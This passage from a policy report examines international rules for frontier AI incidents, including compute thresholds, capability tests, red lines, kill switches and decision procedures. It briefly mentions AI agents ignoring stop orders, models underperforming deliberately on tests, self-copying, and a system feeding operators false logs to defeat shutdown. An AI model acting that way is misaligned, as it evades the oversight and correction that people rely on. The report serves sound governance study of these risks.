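Some campaigners want governments to stop frontier development instead of writing rules for incidents. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* contains one such demand. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* that the French group Pause IA had called a march for 14 November, from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty to end the AI race.

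Unlike incident rules, a moratorium on training more capable models would spare officials from having to judge each new model's dangers as it appears. Existing agents could still cause incidents, so governments would also need warning rules. A moratorium also needs the same six parts as any other rule. Its drafters would have to define which training must stop, what evidence would prove a breach, and what must happen before development can resume.

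Instead of answering this demand directly, governments have mostly explained why they want AI development to continue. The signatories in Paris described responsible development as a driver of "economic, scientific, and social progress". Burnham spoke of healthcare and jobs. The leaders behind the Call for Control wanted oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A poorer country might fear that a freeze would make the present gap permanent. Trump has objected that joint rules with China would hurt American companies.

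The argument from benefits is weaker against a moratorium on frontier models only, because hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, though they would lose whatever future models might have discovered. The fear of falling behind is also a weaker objection to a joint halt that each side could verify. A government that rejects a general moratorium could still accept a conditional one, in which a stated event requires every party to stop training similar models until investigators understand the cause. One such event could be a model resisting shutdown in testing.

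### From an aim to a rule: an illustration

All three government initiatives include some version of the aim "AI must remain under human control". The rule below, which no government has proposed, illustrates how drafters could make that aim usable.

The first step is to replace "control" with events that someone can observe. One is an agent that keeps acting after an authorised person has ordered it to stop. Another is an agent that enters a computer without the owner's permission, as in several of the 2026 incidents. The drafters then have to decide who would notice these events first. That is usually the developer or the owner of the affected computer, so the evidence should come from them. Adding the other parts gives this rule:

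> A developer that has reasonable grounds to believe that its AI agent has ignored an order to stop, or has entered a computer in another country without permission, must within one hour suspend every copy of the agent that it controls. The grounds must come from activity logs or a documented report from the owner of an affected computer. The developer must also keep the logs, and must inform its home government within six hours of having those grounds. The home government must warn each affected government within 24 hours of the same moment, and must order the suspension if the developer has not acted. The suspension ends after 14 days unless the home government's AI security institute finds that the fault remains. The parties review this rule every year.

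The objections in the next table are inferences from positions that the governments have taken and from their interests.

| Part | Draft | Likely objections |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent ignores an order to stop or enters a foreign computer | Intelligence agencies enter foreign computers on purpose, and neither Washington nor Beijing would agree to report it. Washington may also want to cover only threats to national security. |
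| Standard of evidence | Reasonable grounds from logs or an owner's report | Washington could fear false reports designed to get an American agent switched off. Beijing could distrust evidence that an American company controls. |
| Responsible party | The developer, then its home government | Washington would resist a duty to give its companies orders for another state's benefit. Russia wants each state to decide for itself how to control AI. |
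| Action | Suspend every copy that the developer controls | American companies that keep their weights private could lose a whole service. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights would have to suspend only the copies it runs. |
| Deadline | One, six and 24 hours | Both could say that investigators need longer, and that an early warning might reveal an unrepaired flaw. |
| Review | The home state's institute decides on a restart | Each government would suspect the other's institute of protecting its own companies, but neither would welcome foreign inspectors. |

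The objection about intelligence agencies would probably end the negotiations unless the drafters exempted deliberate state operations. The exemption has a drawback, because an accident involving a military or intelligence agency's AI agent is among the most dangerous to misread. But the rule would still cover companies' AI agents, like those behind the known incidents of 2026.

Other fixes are easier. The drafters could require owners to include enough log data in their reports for the developer to check them. They could limit the first suspension to the copies working on the same task, and extend it if the fault appeared elsewhere. If the United States still rejected any duty to suspend, the parties could adopt the warning requirement on its own, since a warning burdens the sender much less than a shutdown would.

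The Medicare case shows another gap in the draft. A developer that never checks its logs may never have reasonable grounds for belief, so its deadline would never start. The rule should therefore require developers to monitor their agents. In Paris, developers recognised the importance of "real-time monitoring" for new capabilities. Drafters could make this a requirement and extend it to agents' actions.

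### Drafting choices

#### Few duties for all, or more duties for some

A rule strict enough to prevent many AI incidents may attract few signatories. Suppose that incidents occur in proportion to computing power, of which the UN panel attributes 75% to the United States, 15% to China and 10% to everyone else. A strict rule that prevents 80% of incidents where it applies would prevent only 8% of the world's incidents if both the United States and China stayed out. A mild rule that prevents 20% but covers everyone would do better. But the strict rule would prevent 68% if the United States joined, even without China.

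The assumption is crude, but based on these figures, strict rules seem to achieve little unless at least one of the two leaders accepts them. Drafters can also combine the approaches by writing one short duty for everyone, such as answering a warning, and optional protocols for states willing to do more. Other states could then join a protocol later without renegotiating the main text.

#### Deliberate ambiguity

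Diplomats sometimes choose a vague word because a precise one would prevent agreement. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China. The word let Washington note this view without clearly endorsing it, and the two governments have based their relationship on it for more than 50 years.

Vagueness worked there partly because nobody had to act on the word within an hour. If an incident rule were that vague, officials would discover their disagreement during the emergency. Ambiguity is safer in a preamble, where governments can mean different things by "human control", than in a trigger or a deadline. Vagueness can also discourage governments from signing. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* recalls that Britain refused to sign the 2025 summit text in part because it lacked practical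 clarity.

Some differences in wording may be accidental. The Élysée and Dutch versions of the Paris text include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the version on the Prime Minister of Canada's website omits it. The word creates no duty in that list, but a similar discrepancy in a deadline would matter. Signatories should therefore name one official version.

#### States with and without frontier developers

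A government with no frontier developer in its jurisdiction cannot order one to suspend an agent, but it can promise to keep a contact point open at all hours, preserve evidence from affected computers, and keep a warning confidential while engineers repair the flaw. States that host developers would have heavier duties, and might help other states test models and investigate incidents in return for these commitments.

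Unequal duties can cause lasting resentment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives a special status to states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and many other members complain that these states have been slow to disarm. An AI rule could avoid fixed classes of states by basing duties on circumstances that can change, for example by giving heavier duties to any country that hosts a company training models above a threshold.

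#### Whether companies sign

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined the Paris Declaration even though their home government did not sign it. This is a strong argument for including companies, which also run the agents and hold the logs. But a company can refuse, as Google and Meta in effect did, whereas a government that accepts a duty can impose it on every developer under its authority. Companies that help write the text can also weaken it with phrases such as "as appropriate".

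Joint signature also makes responsibility harder to assign. In the Paris alert clause, "policy makers, researchers and developers" all commit to sharing information, so each could expect another to send the warning. Drafters could keep the governments' duties in the main text and put the companies' promises in a separate annex that names a responsible office at each company. A government would then remain responsible for warning its neighbours even if a company broke its promise.

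## Setting the thresholds that call for action

The Call for Control that the President of Finland published mentions capability thresholds but gives no values for them. To set a threshold, governments first have to choose what to measure. They can measure the computation that went into a model, what the model can do in tests, what it has done in use, or the harm it has caused. Measuring early leaves more time to act but reveals less about whether the model is dangerous.

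| Threshold | Example | Who can measure it | When it warns | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | The developer and, roughly, the data centre's owner | Before training starts | Train more efficiently, build on another model, or spend the computation after training |
| Tested capability | A model completes a simulated network attack | The developer, or outside testers with access | After training, and before release if the developer waits for the result | Choose easy tests or give the model too little time; the model may also underperform deliberately |
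| Observed behaviour | An agent ignores an order to stop | The developer, from its logs, and sometimes the owner of an affected computer | Sometimes before any harm | Keep poor logs, or call the behaviour an ordinary fault |
| Harm done | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Victims, hospitals, insurers and governments | Too late for the first victims | Dispute the cause, or treat one event as several small ones |

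The figures for harm come from California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. Governments can combine the four kinds of threshold. Participants in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that each threshold should have its own purpose, such as deciding whether a model needs closer scrutiny or whether its development should pause. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify.

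### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out the adjustment. For a model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

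The formula includes only active parameters, because many models use just some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The table applies the formula to models whose developers published the figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
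| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The example above | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Just |

DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most of the tests DeepSeek published, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the computation. A training threshold of 10²⁵ operations would therefore have covered Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek-V3.

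Compute is still attractive to regulators because a developer has to plan it in advance, so a government can ask for a risk assessment before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the regulatory burden falls on few firms. But outsiders often have to guess the figures. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact computation they use.

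### Why compute becomes a weaker measure

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, which is within the range of published estimates. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is under every threshold now in law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

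A developer can also produce a dangerous model without an enormous training run of its own by building on someone else's model. It can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, or fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further and typically takes less than 1% of the original computation.

Thresholds leave a larger gap around inference, the computation a model uses after training. A model that works on a problem for an hour can often solve what it would get wrong in a minute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If inference had half the weight of training, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and allowed 100 times as much computation per answer would count the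 same as one trained with 10²⁶ operations without the extra inference. This measure is hard to apply because the user often decides how long a model runs, and may do so months after its release.

The gap is also growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Both *Beyond Training* and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) conclude that compute is useful for a first selection of models to examine. This supports using a compute threshold to trigger a notification and a test, but does not justify assuming that a model below it is safe.

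### Compute thresholds in four jurisdictions

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Legal position | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ | AI Act, Article 51; duties in force since August 2025 | The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks, assesses and reduces risks, and reports serious incidents |
| United States, federal | None in force | President Trump revoked a 10²⁶ reporting rule in January 2025 | Nothing |
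| United States, California | More than 10²⁶, counting later fine-tuning | State law, in force since January 2026 | The developer publishes safety information and reports critical incidents |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶, with two further conditions | AI Basic Act and decree, in force since 22 January 2026 | The operator manages risks over the system's life and reports to the ministry |
| China | No binding figure | Guidance and draft standards | Stricter safeguards for riskier uses |

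The EU's figure only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding 10²⁵, and the Commission can designate a model below that figure on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The Commission could therefore still designate an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3.

South Korea's threshold is narrower than the number alone would make it. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the possible duties, including a risk management plan and measures to protect users.

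GCSP describes a tier near 10²⁶ in a framework from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. That figure is better read as a reference point than a limit. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a system for grading risks, and a later draft standard sorts AI applications into five security levels, according to China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. When applications are graded, the same model could face light rules in a translation service and strict ones in a power station. This approach suits everyday risks but gives little warning about a model that escapes before it is put to use.

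In April 2025, a threshold of 10²⁵ covered about 15 times as many publicly available models as one of 10²⁶, but by the end of 2028 it may cover only about twice as many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of models above 10²⁵ at about 30 in April 2025, and the number above 10²⁶ at two. Its forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 (range 103 to 306) and 81 (range 45 to 148), both with wide margins.

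Even these counts are uncertain. In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model anywhere yet met South Korea's 10²⁶ standard, although outside researchers had already counted two. The most likely explanation is that the researchers relied on estimates the developers had not confirmed. An international rule would need to state whose estimate to use when a developer publishes nothing.

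### Testing for a capability

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and limits on release, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. To turn such a threshold into a shared rule, governments would have to agree on the test, the score that triggers action, the comparison group and the margin of error.

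#### A biological example

OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model's biological capability as "high" if the model gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 would. The fixed date is sensible because internet searches now often return AI answers, so a comparison group using today's internet would already receive some of the help that the testers want to measure.

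Anthropic quantified a similar threshold when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, while another also had the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic considered the added risk acceptable if the model improved scores by a factor of 2.8 or less, and significant if the factor was five or more.

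The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. But each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Within those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). The results did not rule out a dangerous level of help, and Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

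Making a pathogen also takes much more than a good written plan. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial does not show what newer ones can do, and any threshold that depends on laboratory trials will always lag behind the latest release in this way.

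#### A cyber example

At the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes this requirement.

Testers can't try cyberattacks on a real power grid, so they use simulations. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

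Suppose governments had set the threshold at success in half of all attempts. Three successes in ten attempts is below that, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the range to 21–40%, which would show that the model was below the threshold. The comparison with people was also rough, because the 20 hours was an estimate and no group of experts had been timed on the same task. And the simulated network had no defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

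A shared rule would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and the tools and computation allowed for each. Otherwise a developer could get a low score by stopping the model early. Governments would also need enough people to check the results. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

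### Behaviour and harm

No set of tests covers every situation an agent will meet. Thresholds based on behaviour, such as the two triggers in the draft rule above, do not depend on predicting what a model might do, but a single event can be ambiguous. If an agent keeps running after an order to stop, it may have resisted the order, or a broken connection may have kept the order from arriving. Drafters could require proof that the agent received the order, but the developer may be the only one who has that proof.

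Harm is the hardest of the four to deny, but thresholds based on it suit emergency aid and compensation better than prevention. Records of harm can also help correct the other thresholds. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) argues that incident monitoring can supply the evidence to identify, refine and enforce limits on AI. For example, if several serious incidents involved models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, governments would know that this threshold was too high.

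### Red line proposals

The September 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now supported by more than 300 prominent figures, calls for enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It does not list them, but its organisers give examples. Some restrict how people use AI, such as for nuclear launch decisions, social scoring or mass surveillance. Others would bar developers from building AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, or AI that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

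The organisers report that six workshops in five countries identified the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. They describe this as independent convergence, but the campaign convened the workshops, so they are open to the same selection bias as other expert talks.

Governments have shown some interest. At the UN in September 2025, China called for AI to remain under human control and for states to prevent autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. Segerie, one of the campaign's lead organisers, points out that Trump offered to pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the ban on biological weapons. A year later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for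 international red lines on AI*). But by early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a list.

The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, is a narrower sequel to the campaign. It calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, until developers can do it safely. It asks them to turn the limits companies now set for themselves into a common threshold that independent experts verify.

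OpenAI's 2025 framework offers one starting point. It treats self-improvement as critical if AI produces a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. An auditor could check this more easily than a ban on "dangerous self-improvement", but would have to separate the AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. The threshold is also crossed only after months of rapid progress, when it may be too late to slow down.

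#### Are red lines too vague to enforce?

When the call appeared, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned that the call's supporters faced "an uphill battle turning words into action". The wording of many proposals supports this doubt. A ban on AI "capable of" copying itself could cover any agent that can rent a server and move files, but a ban on AI that has copied itself would not apply until the copying had happened. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed that AI must not show "inappropriate bias", which governments would interpret very differently. It also acknowledged that some of its red lines did not fully meet its own criteria.

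The campaign's organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should settle the exact wording together. This explains why the call is short, but not whether scientists and diplomats could agree on the wording. Their better reply is that companies have already started to turn red lines into working rules, such as OpenAI's instruction to halt development. Yet OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached the level that triggers a halt, so governments would still have to provide a common definition and an outside judge. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls for such tests to be ready before any model comes close to a red line.

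An AI agreement could follow arms control treaties by putting a short prohibition in the main text and the tests and scores in an annex. The Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its broad ban with lists of chemicals, quantities that states must declare, and inspectors. Its members have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains a broad ban but no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The comparison with AI is limited because a model's abilities, unlike a chemical's formula, can change with a new tool or more computing time.

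### Keeping a threshold up to date

A government that waits until a model reaches a red line has no time left to prepare, so the threshold for action should be lower. How much lower depends on how fast models improve. If safeguards take eight months to build, and the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four to seven months, the rate in the study the UN panel cites, governments should act when models can handle tasks a quarter to just under half as long as the dangerous ones.

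Progress also makes any fixed compute threshold obsolete, but people disagree about which way to move it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls for raising the threshold so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have also pressed for a higher EU threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. But if better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computation, the threshold should fall.

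Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It should rise if the rule is meant to single out the world's most advanced models, and fall if the rule is meant to catch every model that could help someone make a pathogen. The falling threshold will eventually cover so many models that regulators would do better to test for that capability directly. Governments could use separate thresholds for the two purposes.

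The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). California's law at least requires a state agency to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, but any change still requires the legislature to act.

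An international review clause could go further by setting a date for revising the figures, a method for doing so, and a default if the parties don't agree. For example, technical experts could propose new figures every six months, based on recent tests and incidents, and the figures would take effect unless enough parties objected. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a comparable procedure. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member after six months, without members having to ratify them. For AI, the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto over changes, so the default would matter most when they disagreed. If the old figure stayed in place, whichever country benefited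 from it could block every revision, whereas letting it expire would give both a reason to negotiate a new one.

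## Deciding who acts, on what evidence and with what measures

Once a model crosses a threshold, governments still have to choose a response. They could send a warning or switch off a model that millions of people use. The stronger measure does more harm if the alarm is false, so officials need better evidence before they take it.

### Seven measures and what they cost

| Measure | Who holds the power today | Cost if the alarm is false |
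|---|---|---|
| Inform others | The developer, and any government that learns of the problem | Staff time and embarrassment; attackers may hear of an unrepaired flaw |
| Assess jointly | The developer, which has the logs and the model; the European Commission can demand access, while most AI security institutes have to ask | A few days of experts' time and some exposure of trade secrets |
| Restrict access | The developer; the US Commerce Department, through export controls; the Commission, within the EU | Customers lose a service, including foreign ones who had no say |
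| Pause or shut down a model | The developer; the Commission, for the EU market; China's internet regulator, for services in China | Every business and hospital that relies on the model has to stop or switch |
| Cut off computing power | Data centre operators and cloud providers; courts can order them to act, but slowly | Other customers of the same data centre lose service too |
| Impose sanctions | National governments; the EU, if its members are unanimous; the Security Council, subject to the veto | Lost trade and probably retaliation |
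| Act against systems abroad | Intelligence agencies and armed forces have the means, but rarely a legal right | Harm to bystanders, and possibly war |

Some powers in the table are poorly suited to AI accidents. Under a 2015 order, the US president can freeze the assets of foreigners behind serious cyberattacks, and the EU has had a similar system since 2019. Both are meant for deliberate attackers, so it is unclear whether they would cover a company that lost control of an AI agent.

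Cutting off a rogue AI system's computing power would be difficult. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut such a system's electricity at short notice. Officials would also have to find the machines first, and backup power could keep them running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. The paper lists cutting the electricity as the last of six escalating measures, after steps such as revoking the agent's passwords, shutting down the model and disconnecting the building from the internet. Officials would need it only if those steps failed, but a capable system could make them fail, for instance by giving its operators false logs.

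The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed a quicker method that uses chips that stop working without a valid licence. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes this idea and a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account. The product is more precise than the chips, so a mistake does less damage. Whoever issues the chip licences could switch off machines in other countries, which would give those countries a reason not to buy the chips.

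American lawmakers want clearer powers to shut models down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems. It would also require the government to consider mandating less drastic measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version. In November 2026, California's governor published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Neither plan was law by early December.

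The federal bill would initially cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. In an example from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm adapts a frontier model for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The bill would probably not cover that firm, but it would cover the model's original developer, which could not control or stop the adapted version.

### How much a confirmed alert proves

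Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that the plans for kill switches don't make clear who would use them, on what, and when. When to use one depends on the probability that an alert is real, which people tend to overestimate.

Suppose that governments receive 1,000 alerts in a year, of which 10 are real. Investigators check them all, confirming 90% of the real alerts, which is 9, and wrongly confirming 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. Only 9 of the roughly 59 confirmed alerts are real, or about 15%. Most confirmed alerts are false, even though the check is usually right, because false alerts far outnumber real ones.

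A second check with the same error rates would raise the figure to about 77%, if it used different evidence. Two teams that read the same false log will make the same mistake. Assessing alerts jointly would help, because the affected country can contribute data from its own computers, which the developer does not control.

Meteorologists use a cost-loss rule to decide when an uncertain warning justifies action, such as protecting a crop from frost. If acting costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the danger is real with probability p, then acting saves pL on average. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. The next table applies the rule to an incident that would cause $1 billion in damage. The costs are illustrative, and each measure is assumed to prevent the whole loss.

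| Measure | Cost | Probability needed | Unchecked alert (1%) | One check (15%) | Two checks (77%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn other governments | $1 million | 0.1% | Act | Act | Act |
| Suspend one agent | $5 million | 0.5% | Act | Act | Act |
| Suspend the model for a day | $50 million | 5% | Wait | Act | Act |
| Shut down the model for weeks | $500 million | 50% | Wait | Wait | Act |

If governments shut down a model for weeks after each of the 58 confirmed alerts, they would spend about $29 billion to prevent $9 billion in damage. Suspending it for a day after each alert would cost about $2.9 billion and, on the same assumption, prevent the same amount of damage.

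Acting on a warning prevents only part of the loss. Once officials have taken a mildly disruptive step, they should count only the extra loss that a stronger one would prevent. If suspending the agent has already stopped most of the damage, shutting down the whole model may no longer be worth the disruption, even if the alert is certainly real. Milder steps also give officials time for the second check.

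The rule's result depends on whose losses officials count. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have paid for a suspension while Australia bore most of the risk. An American official who ignored losses abroad might have found no probability high enough to justify suspending the agent. Governments that adopt the rule together therefore need to agree to count damage in other countries.

Britain's debate about an AI kill switch centred on how much a national shutdown power could achieve. MPs proposed a power to close data centres if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk", according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Members of the House of Lords made a similar demand, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous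 model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good objection to blocking access to a foreign model, but it is much weaker if the dangerous system is running in a British data centre, because closing the data centre could then prevent harm in many countries.

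### Precaution and the worst outcome

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for an event that has never happened, such as a permanent loss of control. Two other rules require less information.

Under the precautionary principle, governments may act against a threat of serious or irreversible harm before scientists are sure of it. The 1992 Rio Declaration states this principle for the environment and calls for cost-effective measures. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) combines the principle with proportionality, proposing that restrictions match the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. When scientists disagree about the risk, it proposes that regulators rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate.

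A government can also choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. In the example above, a long shutdown would at worst waste $500 million, while waiting could lead to a loss of $1 billion. A government that followed this rule would shut down a model after each of the 1,000 alerts, spending $500 billion to prevent $10 billion in damage.

The rule is more sensible when the worst outcome is permanent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments halt development. The cost-loss rule leads to the same conclusion for anyone who considers extinction an almost unlimited loss. But officials who plan for the worst also have to consider the worst outcome of acting. An attack on a rival's data centre, for example, could lead to nuclear war.

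Existing laws and plans lean in different directions:

- The EU's treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy, and its AI Act works in a similar way when it presumes that models above its compute threshold pose a systemic risk.
- Britain's national risk assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, which is closer to the cost-loss rule. It leaves out new risks that it rates below one in 100,000 a year or expects more than two years ahead, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*.
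- Under the American bill, the government could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident had occurred. This is stricter than either, although the bill's definition of an incident includes a system that interferes with an order to shut it down, even if nobody has been hurt.
- California's recommendations are more precautionary. They would allow the state to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors before it causes any harm.

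Governments may be able to prepare for AI crises without settling which decision rule is right. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises under five such rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions was useful in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed system in 32%. The study was a small pilot that covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the ranking could easily change.

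### Four ways of deciding

Governments that follow the same rule can still disagree about the probability, so they also need a procedure for reaching a decision.

#### Consensus

Any NATO member can request consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, which the allies conduct by consensus. Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. The allies met the next day at Poland's request, and NATO announced a new air defence operation on 12 September.

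Consensus worked less well in February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Belgium were blocking NATO preparations to defend Turkey because they thought planning for a war would make it more likely. Turkey invoked Article 4 on 10 February. The allies agreed six days later, but only after moving the decision to a committee in which France did not sit. So one member can force a meeting, but a decision still depends on the others agreeing. A similar procedure for AI would let members share evidence but would be too slow to stop an AI agent.

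#### Expert advice to one official

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) asks a committee of experts for advice and then decides alone whether to declare an international health emergency. The experts met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to consider the new coronavirus and were divided, so the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited. They met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which Tedros made that day. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox, although nine committee members were against it and six were in favour.

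This procedure can produce a decision when experts disagree, and it makes one person answerable for it. But the declaration only lets the WHO issue recommendations, and many governments did little about the coronavirus until March 2020. The declaration also used to have only one level, which discouraged early use. Since September 2025 the rules have included a second, higher level called a pandemic emergency. An AI alarm would benefit from levels too, because the lowest could require only steps that are easy to take.

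#### Majority vote

In September 2015, when large numbers of refugees were arriving in Greece and Italy, EU interior ministers voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers to other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. The decision was legally binding and took only weeks to reach, but Hungary accepted nobody. Poland had voted in favour, but after a change of government it accepted nobody either. EU countries relocated fewer than 35,000 of the 160,000 people provided for under this plan and an earlier one. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken the law, long after the programme had ended.

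A majority vote is a poor way to make a reluctant government act. If a council of states outvoted the United States on suspending an American model, only American officials could carry out the decision.

#### Authority delegated in advance

The fastest procedure is to give one official advance authority to act. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic managers, without waiting for the president, ordered every civilian aircraft to land, and about 4,500 did so safely within a few hours.

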